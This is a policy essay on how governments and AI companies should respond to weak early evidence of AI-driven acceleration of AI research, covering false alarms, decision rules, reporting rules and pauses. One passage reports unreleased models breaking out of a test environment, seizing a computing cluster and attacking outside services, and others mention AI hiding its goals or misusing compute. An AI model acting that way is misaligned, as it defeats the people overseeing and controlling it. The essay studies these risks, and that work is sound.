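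A motive to warn can weaken a warning as evidence. In an invented example, a disinterested expert would issue a warning 80% of the time if runaway acceleration was coming and 10% of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the warning should raise a 20% estimate to 67%. A company that benefits from the attention might issue the same warning 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. The ratio is 1.5, so the estimate should rise only to 27%. A strong enough motive could make the warning worthless as evidence, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if companies were more likely to warn when there was no danger.

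There are also reasons to doubt that the warnings are only marketing. In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record by citing decisions that went against its commercial interests, including holding Mythos back for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Giving up sales is stronger evidence of sincerity than a statement, although withholding a model can also attract publicity. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report also made AI's speedup look smaller than the private version did. A company trying to impress investors with the speed of its research would have had reason to do the opposite.

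Many employees seem to hold similar fears in private. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. This is evidence that the concern is sincere, but sincere beliefs can be wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

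Critics also make arguments that don't depend on anyone's motives, such as Anthropic's interest in selling shares. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't change course when an approach was obviously failing. Evidence like this bears directly on whether AI can take over research.

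### Missed events cost credibility too

A government could protect its reputation from false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but it would then risk missing the event, which would also make its warnings inaccurate. In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service. People with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter.

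Tornado forecasters have faced this trade-off. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had desensitised many residents, and it put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70% by 2015, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%. Some of the missed storms were of little concern. Simmons and Sutter had already estimated that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading detection for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

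Volcano research makes a stronger case for tolerating false alarms. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied a forecasting method to past data from Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. The method would have produced 40 false alarms, but acting on its forecasts could have reduced losses by about 90%. This estimate assumes people would still have stayed off the mountain after dozens of needless closures. Ardid and colleagues therefore support lower warning thresholds only if authorities can maintain public trust and compliance as alerts become more frequent.

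Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Most forecasters on one panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

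Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94%.

Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have done quite well. This fits the ledger's assessment of the 90% prediction, because a claim can miss its date and still be closer to the truth than the forecasts of people who dismissed it. A government that added a year to company leaders' dates would have been better prepared than one that stopped listening to them.

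However, Todd scored forecasts of AI capabilities, not of runaway acceleration. AI could keep beating expectations on benchmarks while bottlenecks limited its effect on research. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so they did not underestimate everything.

### Wording a warning

Stating a probability should help forecasters stay credible, because a single false alarm is then weaker evidence that they are unreliable. Suppose people think a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If the forecaster is reliable, the event follows as often as the warning states. If not, it follows only 5% of the time. The table shows how likely people should think it is that the forecaster is reliable after a false alarm.

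| Probability stated in each warning | After one false alarm | After three false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 34% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

A forecaster loses little credibility from one false alarm after giving an event a 25% chance, but loses most of it after giving a 90% chance. If the event follows the first 25% warning, trust in the forecaster rises from 50% to 83%.

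Real people may not reason like this, but there is some experimental support. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people trusted warnings that gave a probability more than the standard warning, which only marks an area on a map. The probabilities also helped them understand how likely a tornado was, but colour-coding the probabilities caused several misunderstandings.

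People can drop the probability from a warning as they repeat it. OpenAI stated "concerns" about GPT-2, but three years later Shibuya titled an account of the model "too dangerous to release". A government should therefore put the probability in the headline and first sentence of a warning, where it is harder to leave out.

It also helps to say beforehand what would count as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, but 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied. If a government publishes its reasons and criteria in advance, people have better grounds for considering a failed warning reasonable.

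*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, which *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later scored. Progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. Pass-or-fail grading would have marked most of those predictions wrong. Grading the pace showed how late they were, which is more useful to someone planning a response.

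Runaway acceleration can happen only once, so a warning about it needs to include smaller predictions that people can check sooner. A company that reports that its pace has doubled could give a probability that its next three models will keep up that pace, and state what result would suggest a plateau. It could also name an outside organisation to score the predictions, and give it access to the same unreleased models and internal data that the company used to make them.

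## Policy error: when acting on weak evidence is right

A government that sees an automation milestone can make the mistake of acting when runaway acceleration isn't coming, or of failing to act when it is. Stronger evidence would make both mistakes less likely, but waiting for it leaves less time for action to help. Whether to act on weak evidence therefore depends on how likely runaway acceleration is and how much harm each mistake would do.

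### What each mistake costs

Needless action delays the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If so, delaying all AI by a year could lead to many deaths. Slowing only the development of new models would do less harm, because people could still use the existing ones.

An early rule may also target the wrong mechanism. A government might limit the size of training runs because it expects larger models to cause the acceleration. If better algorithms cause it instead, the limit imposes burdens without preventing much harm. It may also be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

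A company or country can also lose its lead by being cautious. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If one of those competitors ends up leading the field, the delay could increase the danger. A false alarm may also make people take later warnings less seriously, though nobody knows by how much.

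Failing to act can allow irreversible harm. In a 2026 report on automated AI R&D, IFP, an American policy think tank, describes three ways this could happen. AI could make biological or cyber attacks easier before anyone has built defences. Models could improve faster than companies' systems for monitoring and controlling them. One company could gain enormous power by keeping models far more capable than anyone else's. Control already fails sometimes. In July, unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. That incident makes loss of control more plausible, but it is weak evidence on whether runaway acceleration is coming.

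A government that waits too long may also end up with costly and ineffective rules. IFP expects the public to demand action if serious harm appears, and governments might then rush into crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier edition's warning that if capabilities leapt suddenly, waiting could "even make mitigation impossible".

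The dilemma is especially difficult for loss of control, because preparing for it takes a long time. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), if the risk is substantial, addressing it would require a lot of advance work on technical safety, testing and government capacity. If progress is extremely rapid and AI systems often hide their real goals, there may not be enough time to do this work after the risk becomes clear.

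Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm would be severe. The company therefore addresses some risks now and defers others until it knows more about the relevant capabilities. It expects to foresee the deferred risks in time, as long as safety research speeds up along with everything else. That condition would be hardest to meet under runaway acceleration.

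Both editions of the international report describe the dilemma without recommending particular policies. A government deciding whether to act also needs to weigh the probability of harm against the cost of preventing it.

### A rule for acting

A simple rule is to act if:

Probability of runaway acceleration × loss × share of the loss averted > cost of acting

The loss is the harm that runaway acceleration would do if nobody acted. The downside of acting includes delayed benefits and lost ground to rivals. For simplicity, we assume this downside is the same whether or not runaway acceleration is coming.

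In the earlier invented example, seeing the three milestones raised a government's estimate from 20% to 22%, 47% and 71%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss is 100 units. A strong measure would avert 60% of it if the government acted at the early milestone, but only 40% at the middle one and 10% at the late one, because less time would remain. A weaker measure would avert a third as much.

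| Milestone | Probability | Expected benefit of the strong measure | Worth a cost of 15? | Expected benefit of the weaker measure | Worth a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest coding uplift | 22% | 13 | No | 4.4 | Yes |
| AI leading most research | 47% | 19 | Yes | 6.3 | Yes |
| Sustained doubling of progress | 71% | 7 | No | 2.4 | Yes |

The strong measure is worth taking only at the middle milestone. At the early one, the evidence is slightly too weak, since the probability of runaway acceleration would have to be at least 25%. At the late one, the measure would not be worth taking even if runaway acceleration were certain, because it would avert a loss of only 10 and cause a loss of 15. A government that insists on near-certainty before acting could therefore get it only when the measure is no longer worth taking.

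The early milestone has very little effect on the decision, so a government that acts at this point is acting mainly on what it already believed. Its estimate was 20% before the milestone, which already gave the strong measure an expected benefit of 12. The milestone raises this to 13, which would change the decision only for a measure costing between 12 and 13.

Two governments that agree on the evidence and the costs could therefore both be right, by their own estimates, to act differently if they started from different estimates. A government that began at 8%, the median superforecaster's estimate for a tripling of the pace before 2029, would reach 9%, 24% and 47% at the three milestones. The strong measure would then never be worth 15, and the weaker one would be worth 2 only at the middle milestone.

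### Acting now or waiting

The rule compares acting with never acting, but a government can also wait and act later. Suppose it has seen only the early milestone. If AI never leads most research without modest coding uplift, the chance that the middle milestone will appear is 43% in the example.

If the government waits and takes the strong measure only when the middle milestone appears, it has a 43% chance of a net benefit of 4, or an expected net benefit of about 1.7. Taking the strong measure immediately has an expected net loss of about 2, so waiting is better. With the weaker measure, acting immediately is better because delay loses more than better evidence gains. The expected net benefit is 2.4 for acting immediately and 1.8 for waiting.

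The same numbers give an upper limit on the value of better evidence. If the government could find out at the early milestone whether runaway acceleration was coming, it would take the strong measure only when necessary. It would have a 22% chance of averting a loss of 60 at a cost of 15, which is worth about 10 on average. Since waiting is worth a little under 2, perfect information would be worth about 8, or more than half the cost of the strong measure. No real measurement is perfect, but this is a good reason to fund measurements before anything else.

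### When the loss is very large

If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected benefits of the strong measure rise to 132, 188 and 71 at the three milestones, so it is worth its cost of 15 at each one. Acting immediately also becomes better than waiting. At the early milestone, acting immediately has an expected net benefit of 117, compared with about 75 for waiting until the middle milestone. With these probabilities, acting immediately is better whenever the loss is above about 165. People who disagree about whether to act on weak evidence may therefore disagree mainly about how bad runaway acceleration would be.

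This makes the rule easy to abuse, because anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could use it to justify almost any measure. If the loss is a million, the same measure is worth taking at the early milestone even when the probability of runaway acceleration is 1 in 40,000, and nobody can reliably tell that probability from 1 in 4 million.

Critics of AI regulation have made related objections. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly general AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They advise policymakers not to act on such speculative numbers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several members of Congress opposed a state AI bill partly because it addressed future risks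 nobody had yet observed.

Casper and colleagues reply that a lack of observed harm can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also spent years calling for more evidence to delay regulation. These examples show that demanding proof can be dangerous, but the warnings were right in all of them, and a fair test would also count warnings that turned out to be wrong.

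A better answer to the objection is that a large loss also counts against measures that could backfire. Suppose a pause averts 10% of the loss by giving safety researchers more time, but adds 12% because a less careful developer takes the lead. The pause then does more harm than good, and the net harm grows with the size of the loss. When the loss is enormous, the ordinary cost of a measure hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the measure reduces the danger. A speculative loss can therefore justify a very expensive measure on weak evidence, but only if people are confident that the measure would help.

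The objection is also weaker when the probability is 20% than when it is 1 in 40,000. But the 20% is a judgment, and there is no record of past intelligence explosions to check it against. A cautious government could start with measures that would be worthwhile even if the loss or the probability were much smaller than it thinks.

### Reporting and measurement first

A government can take cheap steps on weak evidence and keep expensive ones for when the evidence is stronger. IFP proposes five criteria for early policies on automated AI R&D. They should:

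- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated R&D and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

Reporting requirements come closest to meeting all five. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such policies, including registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on computing power and protection for whistleblowers.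 If a government requires too many companies to register, the main harm is unnecessary paperwork.

Some companies worry that reporting will gradually lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that any stricter rules would come from people acting on what they learned from the reports. This is a good reply if the reports are accurate and officials interpret them well. It is weaker for measures such as the share of code written by AI, which could alarm people who don't know how little it shows about the pace of research.

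IFP wants companies to publish much more about automated R&D, including how much computing power goes to each kind of work and how often people review what AI does. But it would make this publication voluntary and reserve legal requirements for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. It also proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation get at least $84 million a year and be allowed to place staff inside leading companies. Voluntary publication may not be enough, since the measurements most useful for telling a plateau from compounding growth are the ones Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

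### Security and safeguards next

Some protections take so long to build that a government or company has to start before it has good evidence. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. It proposes four safeguards and two deadlines for having them in place.

By the time AI automates most research and engineering inside a company, its staff should still thoroughly understand how it trains its models, tests them and makes sure they are safe. The company should also be able to detect AI agents that misuse its computing power, for example by starting a training run without permission. By the time AI can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, the company should quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risks. It should also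 have enough security to stop well-resourced attackers, its own employees or the AI itself from stealing its software.

Clymer and colleagues describe these thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that waited for a threshold before starting would be late. They recommend strengthening controls step by step as automation increases, based on signs such as the amount of code AI writes and the length of the tasks it can complete. Coding milestones are much better for this than for predicting runaway acceleration. A company whose AI writes most of its code needs a way to check that code, even if progress never accelerates.

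A company passes the paper's automation threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers, which roughly corresponds to a researcher uplift of 2. If Kwa's July estimate of about 2.5 is right, Anthropic had already passed the threshold barely a year after the paper came out, well before anyone could have finished two years of preparation.

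The amount of automation may also be the wrong basis for safeguards. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson's paper for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology (IST), separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which set-ups need stronger safeguards. For example, two companies could use AI to write 90% of their code, while only one of them lets AI choose and run experiments without human approval. A rule based on the share of code written by AI would treat them the same.

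### Pauses last?

Forethought's 2025 proposal would have a company pause on uncertain evidence, even though a pause is the most disruptive response and so seems to need the strongest evidence. The proposal treats AI that could triple the pace of software progress as a dangerous capability, and a doubling of the pace as the warning sign. A company would have to pause if it made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI was plausibly the cause, unless it already had strong protections in place. If AI was very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months would be enough. Even if the cause was unclear, the company would pause temporarily to investigate.

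A doubling could come too late to be useful if progress accelerated suddenly. Forethought therefore adds a test of whether AI can do many research tasks on its own. The test should be easy enough that any model that could triple the pace of progress would pass it. A company whose model passed could investigate with a randomised trial and a staff survey before deciding whether to continue. But the problems that have made METR's trials unreliable would affect such a trial too.

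Forethought's trigger would come before Anthropic's, because it counts only software progress. If software accounts for two-thirds of overall progress, as Greenblatt assumes, doubling the speed of software progress makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic has probably passed this point. Under Forethought's proposal, the company should then pause unless it has, among other things, an outside organisation that approves its most important decisions and security that could keep out a well-resourced state. If a company would fall behind a less cautious competitor, Forethought would exempt it from some of the protections, such as a limit on how fast it develops AI, but not from the pause.

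In the example, a measure at the late milestone averts only 10% of the loss because so little time remains, but a pause can add time. If a late pause lasted long enough for companies to finish their safeguards and so averted 40% of the loss, its expected benefit would be 28 instead of 7. But that works only if rivals pause too, and an agreement between them could take years to negotiate and verify, so there may not be enough time if pauses are left until last.

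So preparation for a pause has to come early, even if the pause comes late. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to gain time, and acknowledged that it is hard to predict how much automation will accelerate progress. IFP supports similar preparation, including technology for checking whether other countries are keeping an agreement. It would define pacing as moving researchers and computing power away from the riskiest automated research once a company crosses a threshold. Those resources could then go towards safety, society's defences or new uses for existing AI, so less would be lost in a false alarm.

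Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues for the opposite order in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*: the United States should pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow down.

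Much of this disagreement is about how long it would take to make very advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown within one country could not be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Early reporting and a modest slowdown might be enough if the necessary work takes a year or two, but if it takes a decade, a pause that begins only once the evidence is strong is likely to come too late.

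### Does each step become normal?

A graded response could also fail because people get used to each step. A company might report that AI writes most of its code, and later that AI leads a quarter of its research. Neither report would seem alarming, because no harm had followed the previous one. Each threshold may also look less serious as the company approaches it, making it tempting to set a higher one instead.

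Anthropic's 2026 policy change could be an example. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for dramatic acceleration. Under the old policy, if a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, reports that the company no longer commits to making such a case at either threshold.

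The timing is suspicious, but there are other explanations. The new version was a rewrite of the whole policy and probably took much longer than two weeks to prepare. Anthropic's main reason was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because admitting it could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and it promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

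Bengio and colleagues report that some companies have acted on early signals instead of explaining them away. In 2025, several developers strengthened their safeguards because a new model had set off an early warning or because they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Those safeguards burdened the developers much less than a pause would have. Together, the cases suggest that people are more willing to admit crossing a threshold when the response is easier to bear, which is a reason to respond in small steps. To stop each step from becoming normal, a government could decide in advance what evidence would trigger the next one and let an outside body judge whether it had appeared.

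### What companies have promised to do

Companies attach very different obligations to their thresholds for automated AI R&D. The table combines Williams and Freund's account of Anthropic's February policy with Bengio and colleagues' comparison of the other companies' frameworks.

| Company | What it does if a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Applies security controls and safeguards |
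| OpenAI, "Critical" | Halts further development until its safeguards and security meet a set standard |
| Amazon | Does not release the model publicly without appropriate protections |
| Microsoft, "High" or "Critical" | Carries out further review and adds protections |
| Anthropic | Pursues the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap |

OpenAI's response is the strictest, but it applies only after progress has sped up fivefold or AI has become a superhuman researcher. Amazon's obligation would do little about runaway acceleration, because a company can automate its research with a model it never releases. Bengio and colleagues add that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are limited, and that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

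Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptably low, though a clause allowed it to relax this if competitors did not take similar precautions. The new policy allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to. The roadmap's goals are public but not binding. Anthropic hopes publishing them will be a "forcing function" that makes its departments work together, and has said that missing them would reflect badly on the company.

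It has also revised them. After initial discussions, Anthropic became sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It still plans to complete the project's first phase, hoping to reach a more confident view. Reconsidering a goal when new information arrives is sensible, but a threshold tied to goals the company can revise guarantees little. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

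Williams and Freund initially criticized the change but came to see it more positively. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

### The six-week delay

Nine months later, Anthropic did delay some of its work, although its policy did not require it to. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*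 (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In Lifland's modelling, the median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or around 6% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's R&D continued, so its researchers could keep improving their methods with the models they already had.

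Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Under the rule for acting, the delay would be hard to justify if it were meant only to slow progress. But Anthropic mainly wanted to improve security and alignment, and Lifland's estimate does not include how much of the loss those improvements might prevent. If six weeks of work stops someone from stealing the model, the delay could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days.

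Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. The table shows Lifland's median estimates of how much each measure would delay later milestones. For the waiting periods, Lifland assumes that the rule stays in force as progress accelerates.

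| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period delays progress more than a single late training run because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

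*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison assumes that the edge is close, which the early milestones cannot show. But the wait is also small by Amodei's own standard, since he wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait would provide only about four months.
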